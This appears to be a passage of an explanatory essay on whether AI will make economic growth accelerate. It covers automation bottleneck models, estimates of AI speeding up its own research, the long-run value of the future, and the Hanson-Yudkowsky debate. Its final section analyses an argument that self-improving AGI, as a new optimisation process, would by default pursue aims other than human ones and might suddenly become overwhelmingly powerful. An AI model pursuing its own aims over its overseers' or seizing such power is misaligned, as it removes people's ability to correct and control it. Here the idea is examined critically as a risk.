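| 2030 | Close to 2% | Over 6% |
| 2040 | Still close to 2% | Nearly 10% |
| 2060 | Incomes 13% above the old trend | Infinite output already reached, unless people must always do some essential tasks |
| 2075 | 2.5% | |

Later growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes in both simulations. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually drops to about 0.5 per cent, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the simulation that continues past patterns, growth looks the same in either case for the next 75 years.

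Growth speeds up for at least fifty years in every version, so this is not really a straight-line model. It supports the straight-line view as a forecast for the next few decades but gives it little support after that. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones likewise expects faster growth only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

The slow version also sits very close to the edge of an explosion. A number Φ (capital phi) summarises how strongly the loop feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, and if the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth is

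Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of Φ is 0.95. With n at 1 per cent, growth would slowly climb to 19 per cent a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would climb only to 9 per cent, and above 1 it would explode. But if the population stopped growing, the same formula gives long-run growth of zero. The data on automation are nowhere near good enough to tell 0.90 from 1, and population growth of 1 per cent forever is well above what the United Nations expects for this century.

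Jones gives newer figures in slides from May 2026 for a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Growth reaches 13 per cent in the faster simulation. In the slower one, incomes are still within 40 per cent of the old trend at the last date marked. He concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

### Is the automation too slow?

Jones's critics mostly accept the idea of weak links but dispute how long they will last. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who takes the 13 per cent figure to be for 2040, expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then. Jones thinks it will take several decades to automate work such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth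 depends on. He adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

His main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and he argues that the pattern will extend to physical work. His conclusion depends mostly on that extension, which progress on computer tasks supports only indirectly. His claim that the elasticity σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck is only partly right, because he expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and a shortage of energy would hold back output in the same way as a shortage of workers. However, people can build power stations much faster than they can raise children.

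Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task by the same proportion. In practice, Coey argues, a task that holds up the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so companies would direct research at it. The model also treats ideas about AI like any others, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from the rest of the economy. It has no digital workers whose number could grow through investment. If digital workers could do the bottleneck tasks, the slow growth of the human workforce would matter much less.

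Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* similarly suggests that if data keeps improving AI systems, the people who work on bottleneck tasks may face the highest risk of automation, and growth could keep accelerating.

A 2026 model by Davidson and three economists gives these objections some formal support. In it, progress in one field helps research in others, and an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The speed of automation still has to be estimated from evidence. Coey acknowledges that naming a missing piece is different from building a better model, and his list includes no estimate of how much faster growth would be.

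The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that what people can achieve depends much more on a vast collection of tools and the cooperation of many specialists than on the cleverness of any one mind. Human abilities have grown enormously since the Stone Age, though human brains have barely changed. Neither a brilliant engineer nor a brilliant AI system could make a modern chip without suppliers, factories and colleagues. On this view, intelligence of one kind is only one of many inputs to economic growth.

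This is a good argument against the idea that a single AI system could quickly outgrow the world economy from inside a laboratory. It is weaker against the version in this section, which assumes that machines replace a wide range of workers and use existing tools. In that case, Vinding's point is a reason to expect many weak links, but it does not show that people will always have to supply them.

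### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Much of this depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a first attempt to measure it. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

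1. The return to research, which is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort that results from more capable AI.
3. The increase in capability that results from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

For the product to exceed 1, the middle number must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. That means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that the figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. Each improvement therefore leads to further but smaller improvements, and continued progress depends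 on adding people and computers.

They also find that the 9 per cent figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon. But the threshold is very uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With their other numbers unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return to it is lower and the threshold is higher.

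In a note published in July by METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The reports behind the 9 per cent figure are also weak evidence, because they come from the people who use or sell the systems:

- Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
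- Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a roughly fourfold gain for its own staff when it released Claude Mythos Preview.
- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that post, Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding tool.

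The figures have clearly gone up, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. Even if writing code takes almost no effort, researchers still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the computers to run them. An eightfold rise in code could therefore accompany a much smaller rise in discoveries. Both sides predict something like this rise in code. People who expect acceleration see it as the early stage of automated research, while Jones would see it as a large improvement in one of the many tasks that research depends on. Results from tests of AI research skill are also mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but often fail at complicated debugging.

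Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could speed up its own development without transforming the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making algorithms faster, and much more slowly at the broader skills that most jobs require. Or it may improve only parts of its own design. If a program already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, even a superhuman programmer can only double its speed. Either would produce a burst of progress that might hardly show up in economic statistics.

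### What output shows so far

So far, AI has had little visible effect on economic statistics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year, and output by 0.8 per cent over the same period.

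Output figures miss some of AI's benefit. People get chatbots free or cheaply, and experiments in which users say how much money they would accept to give them up suggest that they value them at well above the companies' revenue. The best studies of AI at work tend to cover particular tasks and jobs. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that research now covers customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education. A large gain in one of these may raise total output only a little, for the same reason that free software adds only 2 per cent.

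Economists who have forecast AI's effect on output mostly expect little change to the trend. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. That would more than double the recent rate of TFP growth in American private business, but it would only bring growth back to around its twentieth-century pace, so both forecasts fit the straight-line view.

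| Forecast | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year on TFP growth over a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year on TFP growth over a decade |
| Executives in the 2026 survey | 1.4% on productivity over three years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | Incomes 13% above trend in 2060 |
| Jones, all machines improve like computers | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 |
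| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

The lack of acceleration in growth statistics is stronger evidence against the fastest forecasts than against the accelerating view as a whole. Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation starts with the economy growing at 4.2 per cent, which has not happened, so its dates are probably too early. But their model also shows that growth can stay near 2 per cent for decades before it explodes, so we would expect an ordinary growth rate in 2026 on either view.

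The falling income share of computers supports constant growth more directly, because it shows that an input can become much cheaper without coming to dominate the economy. The best new evidence for acceleration is AI's growing contribution to AI research, since electricity and the internal combustion engine raised output but did not take over much of the work of inventing their successors.

Spending on AI is harder to classify. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a pace of about elevenfold every two years. Investors have paid for most of this growth because they expect large profits later, so the spending does not yet show that the loop from output to ideas to output has closed. An economy that grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year can't fund such an expansion for long,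 even with cheaper chips. Unless AI raises output enough to pay for its own computers, the growth of computing power will slow. Progress could then continue at the same rate only if the return to AI research were much higher than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

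## What the future is worth under each view

Over a century, an economy that grows by 50 per cent a year becomes far larger than one that grows by 2 per cent. This is roughly why the forum commenter thought a future of constant growth would be worth much less than one of accelerating growth. But the future could last for billions of years. If there is a limit to how valuable the world can become, slow growth would reach it too, and the delay would hardly matter. If there is no limit, the difference in growth rates matters enormously.

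### Alice, Bob and a thousandth of world output

*Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, the essay the commenter was replying to, describes invented characters who have 0.1 per cent of world output to spend. They care about the total value of the future, which is the sum of the value created each year. They agree that all sentient life has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in exactly 100 years, that no other risk of this kind exists, and that life must end in 100 billion years anyway. They can spend the money on growth, which immediately raises the value created per year by 1 per cent, or on safety, which cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

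If safety work raises the chance of survival from 90 to 90.1 per cent, the expected value of the future rises by 0.1/90, or about 0.11 per cent, because almost all of that value comes after the danger. The percentage is the same however value grows later.

Alice expects value to grow at a constant percentage rate until the end. If value is 1 per cent higher now, it will be 1 per cent higher in every later year, so the total value of the future rises by 1 per cent. She chooses growth, which does nine times as much good as safety in her model.

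Bob expects a burst of growth in which people quickly discover all possible technology and the most valuable way to arrange matter. Value then reaches a plateau, where it barely grows in percentage terms. On this view, spending on growth only brings the plateau forward. If value now grows by 2 per cent a year, a gain of 1 per cent is worth about six months of progress, so people spend an extra six months on a plateau that lasts almost 100 billion years. This raises the total value of the future by about 5 parts in a trillion. Safety does about 200 million times as much good, so Bob chooses it.

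The essay's figures are only illustrative. Bob would choose AI safety on almost any figures, but Alice's choice depends on them. One reader cited a model in which spending $3 billion on AI safety might cut existential risk by one percentage point. The characters have about $80 billion, so at that price even Alice should choose safety.

Alice's model also has the strange consequence that about half the value of her 100 billion years comes in the final 35. This is because about half the total of anything growing at a constant rate falls within the last doubling time, which is 35 years at 2 per cent a year. Her case for growth therefore depends on a 1 per cent gain today still making a 1 per cent difference then. Another reader doubted that it would, because the value of the distant future probably depends on major events such as the launch of self-copying probes to other galaxies. A richer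 economy today might bring the launch forward slightly, but it wouldn't make the probes 1 per cent more effective.

### The limit set by the speed of light

Bob's civilisation can still grow by spreading through space, but it can't spread faster than light. After t years it fills at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, so its volume grows at most in proportion to t³. If every region of space adds the same value per year once settled, total value per year also grows no faster than t³.

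The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years of expansion and 0.0003 per cent after a million. By then, value takes another 260,000 years to double. Some readers disliked calling this a "plateau", because value rises by more each year than the year before. But Bob's conclusion only requires percentage growth to fall towards zero quickly enough.

Suppose the growth option puts civilisation s years ahead, so that value follows (t + s)³. The sum of t³ up to an end date T is about T⁴/4, and the head start adds about s·T³. The gain as a share of the total is therefore

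s·T³ / (T⁴/4) = 4s/T

With s at half a year and T at 100 billion years, the gain is 20 parts in a trillion, four times the gain on a flat plateau. Safety still does over 50 million times as much good.

Even cubic growth may be too optimistic. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that cubic growth assumes each new place keeps producing value, for example from its starlight. If each place instead has a fixed stock of materials that people use up, the value created per year depends on how much new territory they reach that year, which grows only as t².

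Expansion into space also has to end, because the universe is expanding at an increasing rate and carrying distant galaxies out of reach. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that a rocket leaving now could reach galaxies with a redshift of up to 1.7, which means their light has stretched to 2.7 times its original wavelength. For a return journey, the limit is 0.65. Eventually each cluster of galaxies held together by gravity will be isolated. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), our local group will be separate from the surrounding supercluster in about 100 billion years, and most of the matter that people could in principle have settled will be out of reach.

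This gives Bob a better reason to hurry than a slightly longer plateau does. In a comment on the essay, Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated the loss at about a billionth of the accessible universe each year. A six-month head start would save half a billionth, 100 times the gain from the longer plateau. Safety would still do about two million times as much good as the head start.

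### How soon growth would reach a ceiling

The speed of light limits how much matter people can reach, but they might get more value out of the same matter. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. At 100 per cent a year, the economy would reach that size within about 250 years.

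Some readers replied that people can keep improving the quality of life without using more material. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021), Karnofsky tests this with very generous assumptions. He supposes that the best single second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and imagines a person living a whole year of such seconds for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2 per cent would reach this level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For that growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of these lives would have to become about 20 billion times better.

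He accepts that this doesn't prove such growth impossible, since people might discover an experience of almost unlimited value. But a civilisation that understood value well enough to create it would probably work out the best use of matter and quickly approach the limit, instead of improving by 2 per cent a year for thousands of years.

Karnofsky's argument concerns real improvements in what people care about, so it doesn't rule out Horii's case, in which only measured growth stays constant. It also doesn't count against the straight-line view as a forecast for this century, since growth of 2 per cent a year until 2100 would raise output only about fourfold. But it counts heavily against Alice, whose model requires constant growth for ten million times as long as Karnofsky's 8,200 years.

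The ceiling could still be extremely high. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, about ten trillion times the present population. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated human minds, Bostrom's figures imply that about 10³⁸ such minds could exist at once.

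### Can better arrangements of matter keep growth going?

According to the essay, Bob underestimates how much there is to discover. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Just by removing some of them and leaving the rest in place, people could make 2 to the power of 10⁵⁰ different patterns. That number has about a third as many digits as the Earth has atoms, so 100 billion years is nowhere near long enough to try every pattern.

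A civilisation that spreads through space has even more possible histories. It fills a volume proportional to t³ and can rearrange the matter there for a time proportional to t. The number of histories therefore grows like exp(t⁴), at a rate that rises forever. The author imagines future beings who spend millions of years planning and performing a dance larger than the solar system, and who care more about improving it than about settling new galaxies.

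But value depends on how good the best patterns are, which may have little to do with how many exist. Wiblin gives the example of a drinking glass. Atoms can form a glass in countless ways, but he thinks people have already found most of what makes one good, and that a trillion years of research with a galaxy's resources would hardly improve it. More generally, he expects improvement to fade if there is a best possible arrangement and research has diminishing returns. The author answered that people through most of history couldn't imagine better ways of doing things either, so our failure to imagine endless improvement is weak evidence that it won't happen.

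Research on how people combine things gives mixed results. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) counted the combinations of letters, ingredients and drugs that increase the number of things people can make.

| Field | Combinations | Useful combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Language | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
| Drugs | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

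Growth would not stop merely because useful combinations were very rare. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) assumes that any attempt to combine existing goods has a fixed chance of producing a valuable new one. More goods then allow many more combinations, so growth accelerates and never settles at a steady rate. The model supports this argument only if that chance stays fixed and later discoveries add as much value as earlier ones. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen, which suggests that at least one of these assumptions is false.

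The number of possible patterns is also far larger than the number that anyone can test. A civilisation that fills a volume proportional to t³ for a time proportional to t can run a number of trials roughly proportional to t⁴, not exp(t⁴). Intelligent beings would choose their trials well, but we can't infer how well from the size of the space. The author admits to not knowing how fast they could explore it or how much value they would find. The argument shows that physics doesn't rule out Alice's future, but gives little reason to expect it.

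### From output to value

Alice's growth rate applies to value, while the straight-line view is about output. Value and output may grow very differently, because an extra thousand dollars usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one.

Economists often assume that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so income growth of 2 per cent a year raises wellbeing by a constant amount each year, but by a shrinking percentage. If value is instead a small power of output, such as output^0.1, constant output growth of 2 per cent a year raises value by a constant rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. The essay says there is no apparent way to tell which formula is right, but objects to using the logarithm of total world output. Under that formula, creating a second copy of the world would add only a small fixed amount of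 value, when one might expect the value to roughly double.

A reader solved this problem by separating the number of people from how well they live:

value = population × log(output per person)

A second world doubles the population and leaves output per person unchanged, so value doubles. The next table shows how value changes under each formula if output rises by a factor of 10³⁰. The logarithm needs a zero point, so the logarithmic rows assume value is zero at a thirtieth of today's output.

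| How value depends on output | Growth in value when output grows by 2% a year | Value after output has risen 10³⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of output | The same amount each year | 21 times today's |
| Output to the power of 0.1 | 0.2% a year | 1,000 times today's |
| Population × log(output per person), with all growth in income | The same amount each year | 21 times today's |
| Population × log(output per person), with all growth in population | 2% a year | 10³⁰ times today's |

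If value is the logarithm of output and the population is constant, Alice should agree with Bob even if output grows exponentially forever. Value then rises linearly, and a six-month head start adds only about 10 parts in a trillion to the total. One commenter said that on this assumption the straight-line view has already reached the plateau.

Under the population formula, value can grow exponentially only if the number of people does, which the speed of light eventually prevents, or if each life becomes exponentially better. The reader who proposed the formula knew of no suggestion for how lives could improve that way. Ord also doubts that value has grown exponentially even during the recent centuries of exponential economic growth. These points make Bob's model much more plausible than Alice's for the very long run. The height of Bob's plateau still depends on whether a larger population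 is better at all, and people who judge the world by average wellbeing would see no reason to fill a supercluster.

### What a head start is worth

Bostrom estimated that if people could settle the Virgo Supercluster, each second of delay would lose the potential for more than 10¹³ biological lives, or about 10²⁹ simulated ones. Delay still matters much less than existential risk, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people can affect lasts for years or decades. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Wiblin's rate of loss gives the same answer, since losing a billionth of the accessible universe each year for 10 million years adds up to 1 per cent.

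Ord expresses the comparison in a general form. Let v_now be the value created per year today, v_end the value created per year just before humanity's future ends, and d the number of years by which people bring all progress forward. If the end comes on a fixed date, the gain is approximately

(v_end − v_now) × d

Advancing progress by d years replaces d years at today's level with d more years at the final level. The gain can be enormous if the final level is high, but it doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. The gain from surviving a danger does depend on that, because survival preserves every later year. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at a high plateau, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the increase in safety would be much easier to achieve.

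The formula changes if the end also comes d years earlier. This would happen if, for example, people always destroyed themselves soon after inventing a certain weapon. The effect of advancing progress is then

−v_now × d

If advancing progress by d years also makes humanity end d years sooner, people skip d years at today's level and get nothing in return. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) sorts possible endings by whether faster progress would bring them sooner. The death of the sun or an asteroid impact would come at the same time regardless, whereas nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline into bureaucracy could come sooner. The usual economic case for progress assumes that the future never ends, so this problem doesn't arise.

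Alice's preference for growth depends on her fixed end date as well as her constant growth rate. With a fixed end, a six-month head start on an exponential path makes every later moment 1 per cent more valuable. If the end also came six months earlier, the head start would slightly lower the total.

These formulas apply only when every kind of progress advances by the same amount, but real policies advance some kinds more than others. Ord suggests that better defensive technology or greater collective wisdom could lower existential risk, and that moral progress could improve the values that guide humanity for a very long time. The benefits of such changes would grow with the length of the future, so they could matter much more than the head start.

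### Is the straight-line future worth much less?

Suppose the ceiling is 10³⁰ times the value the world creates today. Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds would give about this figure if each life were a hundred times as valuable as a present one. The table shows how long growth would take to reach it.

| How value grows | Years to reach 10³⁰ times today's level | Share of the next billion years |
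|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 170 | 0.00002% |
| 5% a year | 1,400 | 0.00014% |
| 2% a year | 3,500 | 0.00035% |
| 0.3% a year | 23,000 | 0.0023% |
| A constant yearly amount, equal to 2% of today's level | 5 × 10³¹ | All of it |

Growth at 2 per cent takes about 3,300 years longer than growth at 50 per cent to reach the same level. If the future lasts a billion years, this delay lowers its total value by about three parts in a million. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky tries to see charts of the future as an observer billions of years old would. Both paths would look like a sudden jump to that observer.

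Neither civilisation could fill a supercluster so soon, because its ships could travel at most 3,500 light-years in 3,500 years. The claim still fails, because both would have to wait for their ships, and the slower one would begin its expansion at most about 3,300 years later. At a loss of a billionth a year, it would lose about another three parts in a million through this delay.

The result would reverse if humanity's end came at a particular level of technology instead of a particular date. The slow civilisation would then pass through the same levels of value but spend about 20 times as long at each, so its future would be worth about 20 times as much.

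If value has a ceiling, a low growth rate is not enough to make a future of constant growth worth much less than one of accelerating growth.

Growth might stop before value reaches the ceiling. Slow growth would still get there, since even Charles Jones's long-run rate of 0.3 per cent, if it applied to value, would reach the ceiling after 23,000 years. But growth by constant amounts would never get close, and neither would an economy whose population of researchers shrinks. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find makes an early stop a serious possibility, though it supports slowing growth, not the straight-line view. Growth would also have to stop before people could settle other stars, because they could then multiply the population by spreading out, without better technology. Bostrom's biological estimate allows for a ten-trillionfold increase.

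A catastrophe during the extra 3,300 years would also be enough. At a risk of one in 1,000 per year, the chance of getting through them would be only about 4 per cent. But the commenter cannot easily assume this risk while also holding that the straight-line future is safer.

AGI might raise the ceiling on the future's value. Bostrom's estimate for simulated minds is 10¹⁵ times his estimate for biological people, so a civilisation that never learned to create such minds could lose almost all of that value, if simulated lives are worth living. This difference is large enough to make the future worth far more under the accelerating view, but only if the slow civilisation never discovers what the fast one does. If AGI is possible and technology keeps improving for thousands of years, the slow civilisation should eventually build it too. The argument is stronger if growth stays constant because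 machines can't do what the accelerating view assumes they can, since the ceiling would then be low and the future would be worth less under the constant-growth view.

The last premise is that later value counts for less. If its weight falls by 1 per cent a year, a plateau that begins after 170 years is worth about 200 trillion times as much as one that begins after 3,500. Such a discount would fully justify the commenter's claim, but it is hard to defend. It makes sense to discount money because people can invest it and may be richer later, but these reasons do not apply to wellbeing itself. Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when benefits to others would arrive, and he follows most moral philosophers in giving equal weight to people whenever they live. The chance that humanity won't survive is a better reason to give later years less weight, but the catastrophe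 premise already covers it.

Timing also matters on a different moral view, that only people who already exist or will exist anyway count, and that nothing is lost if other possible people are never born. Over the next 40 years, growth of 2 per cent a year would slightly more than double output. Growth of 50 per cent a year would multiply it 11 million times and might bring treatments for ageing within the lifetimes of people now alive, so the accelerating future could be worth vastly more to them. Bostrom accepts that someone with this view has reason to want faster progress, but they would have to weigh the chance of dying of old age against the chance of dying in a catastrophe that faster progress might cause.

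## Whether new optimisation processes override the values of older ones

The forum commenter who set out the two views of growth had a particular reason for thinking that the accelerating future is dangerous. A new optimisation process, the commenter wrote, does not by default respect the values of earlier ones. As a list of premises, the argument is:

1. Past speed-ups came from new optimisation processes.
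2. Each new process served its own criterion, not the criterion of the process before it.
3. AGI would be a new optimisation process.
4. By default, its aims would not be ours.

The first two premises are about history and the other two are forecasts. History supports the forecasts only if AGI would resemble the earlier cases in the ways that matter.

### Yudkowsky's history of optimisation

The argument owes most to Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts as a book. ("Foom" is slang for an AI making itself far more capable in a very short time.)

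In the post *Optimization and the Singularity*, Yudkowsky defines the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. A car taken apart and reassembled at random will almost certainly not even roll, so a process that regularly produces cars is doing something very different from chance. Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how rare the target is. If only one design in a trillion is as good as the one produced, the process has achieved about 40 bits of optimisation, because halving a trillion 40 times leaves about one. Natural selection and human planning both count as optimisers on this definition, though Yudkowsky calls this an approximation, since neither pursues a single consistent goal.

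According to Yudkowsky, nothing in the universe optimised anything for the first nine billion years. Some stars burned longer than others, but they didn't pass on whatever made them last. This changed with the first molecule that copied itself. He supposes that such a molecule had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming by accident and then made ten billion copies. He thinks the errors in those copies mattered far more than their number. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they spread and produced errors of their own. Each round of the search therefore started from the best results so far.

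Animal brains existed for hundreds of millions of years before they became a second optimisation process alongside natural selection. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither worked out how to do it from scratch, and what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans could pass on what they learned through language and later writing, so their inventions accumulated. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

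| Process | What it improves | What stays mostly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Living things | The cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection |
| Human minds | Tools, knowledge and institutions | The human brain |
| Self-improving AI | Anything, including its own design | The laws of physics |

Yudkowsky bases his forecast on the last column. Science builds on earlier science, but scientists have much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He compares this to pushing a wheelbarrow at a speed proportional to the distance already covered, which makes the distance grow exponentially, whereas at a constant speed it would grow linearly. He expects an AI below some threshold of ability to make almost no progress on its own design, and one above it to improve explosively. Cunningham and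 colleagues have since tried to measure such a threshold.

### Does the theory fit the record?

Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, whereas economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many different cases over decades. He then tried to test the theory, reasoning that if growth depends mainly on changes to the optimiser, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest speed-ups. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller ones, and other inventions smaller ones still.

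The record didn't fit this ranking well. Hanson considered five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. At most two of them looked like improvements to evolution itself, and the arrival of human culture is far less noticeable in fossils than any of the five. On his figures, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a broadly similar factor, although the theory seems to predict a much larger increase from the first. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

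Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that he himself hadn't considered farming when thinking of major innovations. He also argued that a better design may not show up in the quantities economists count. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 per cent more energy and hunts 20 per cent better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the new wolves will replace the old ones, and there will be fewer wolves than before.

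Hanson's answer is hard to rebut. If changes to the optimiser had no clear connection with past speed-ups, those speed-ups give no reason to expect one from AI. Yudkowsky's best reply is that human engineers produced the progress in computer chips, so if their minds ran a million times faster, progress should be faster too, even if nobody can say by how much. This is persuasive, but it is an argument about the causes of research and doesn't rely on historical evidence such as fossils or early farming.

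### Inventions that spread

Hanson explains growth differently. Tools help people make other tools, and occasionally a group of tools improve one another so quickly that the whole economy speeds up. He thinks this has happened at most three times in human history. Such a speed-up requires a large community, because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones.

His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who planned in 1962 to use better computer tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of its computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare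 a computer mouse with a mind that can redesign itself. The comparison does leave out the main feature of Yudkowsky's theory, since Engelbart's tools helped people write and communicate but left the thinking to them.

How inventions spread matters for the danger argument because it affects who gains from them. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival. Latecomers to farming and industry fared far better, which Hanson attributes mainly to how easily people could copy each other. He put the chance that a single AI would go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1 per cent, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 per cent.

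*Surprised by Brains*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, is an imaginary argument between two observers at the dawn of humanity. One predicts that in a billion years, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years. The other finds this absurd, and also asks why chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genes with these new creatures, won't do almost as well.

A commenter on the post answered that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the improvements in human brains because useful genes don't easily cross between species. Within the human species, the commenter added, inventions also spread by imitation. Yudkowsky replied that AI would bring the barrier back, because people couldn't install an AI's better algorithms in their own heads. He admitted that the dialogue was only an analogy and proved nothing about AI, and said he wrote it to show how surprising intelligence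 would have seemed before it appeared.

However, people can use an AI system without becoming like one, much as they use a calculator, and chimpanzees never had such access to human minds. People are therefore in a better position than chimpanzees as long as the systems do what their users want. Easy access to AI can't show whether the systems would keep doing so, which is what the fourth premise is about.

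### The Industrial Revolution and the human brain

The commenter groups the Enlightenment, capitalism and the Industrial Revolution as one new optimisation process. They hardly qualify on Yudkowsky's account, because human brains stayed the same. He classes science as an improvement in how people think, powerful enough to shape history but shallow compared with the brain. Hanson doubts that scientific thinking was even the main cause of the Industrial Revolution, since such thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only when the economy was large and dense enough.

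One could still call a market an optimiser. Companies try many products and methods, unprofitable companies close, and others copy the survivors. This process selects for profit, which may differ from what everyone involved wants. But a market consists of people who work, buy, strike and vote, and they can change its rules if they dislike the results. A market also can't function without people, whereas a process made of AI systems might.

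Farming is a similar case. Hanson thinks it began once people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that farming mattered to optimisation mainly because it supported many more brains, and later cities and specialists.

The origin of human intelligence is the better example of a new optimiser, though even that break may have been less sharp than it looks. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear change in its architecture. He says evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

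The economic evidence for acceleration therefore comes largely from different events than the evidence for new optimisers. Economists have some figures for the speed-ups that came with farming and industry, which happened because people learned more and organised themselves better. They have almost no figures for the clearest new optimisers, natural selection and the human mind. The first premise is true of some transitions but doubtful for the measurable ones.

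### What happened to the older processes

The second premise conflates departing from an old process's criterion with harming living creatures. A new process can depart from the old criterion without harming anyone, and it can harm living creatures even if the old process had no values.

| What came before | What came next | Did the older side have values? | Who gained or lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
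| Physics and chemistry | Natural selection | No | Nobody existed to gain or lose |
| Natural selection | Human minds | Natural selection had a criterion but wanted nothing | Humans gained |
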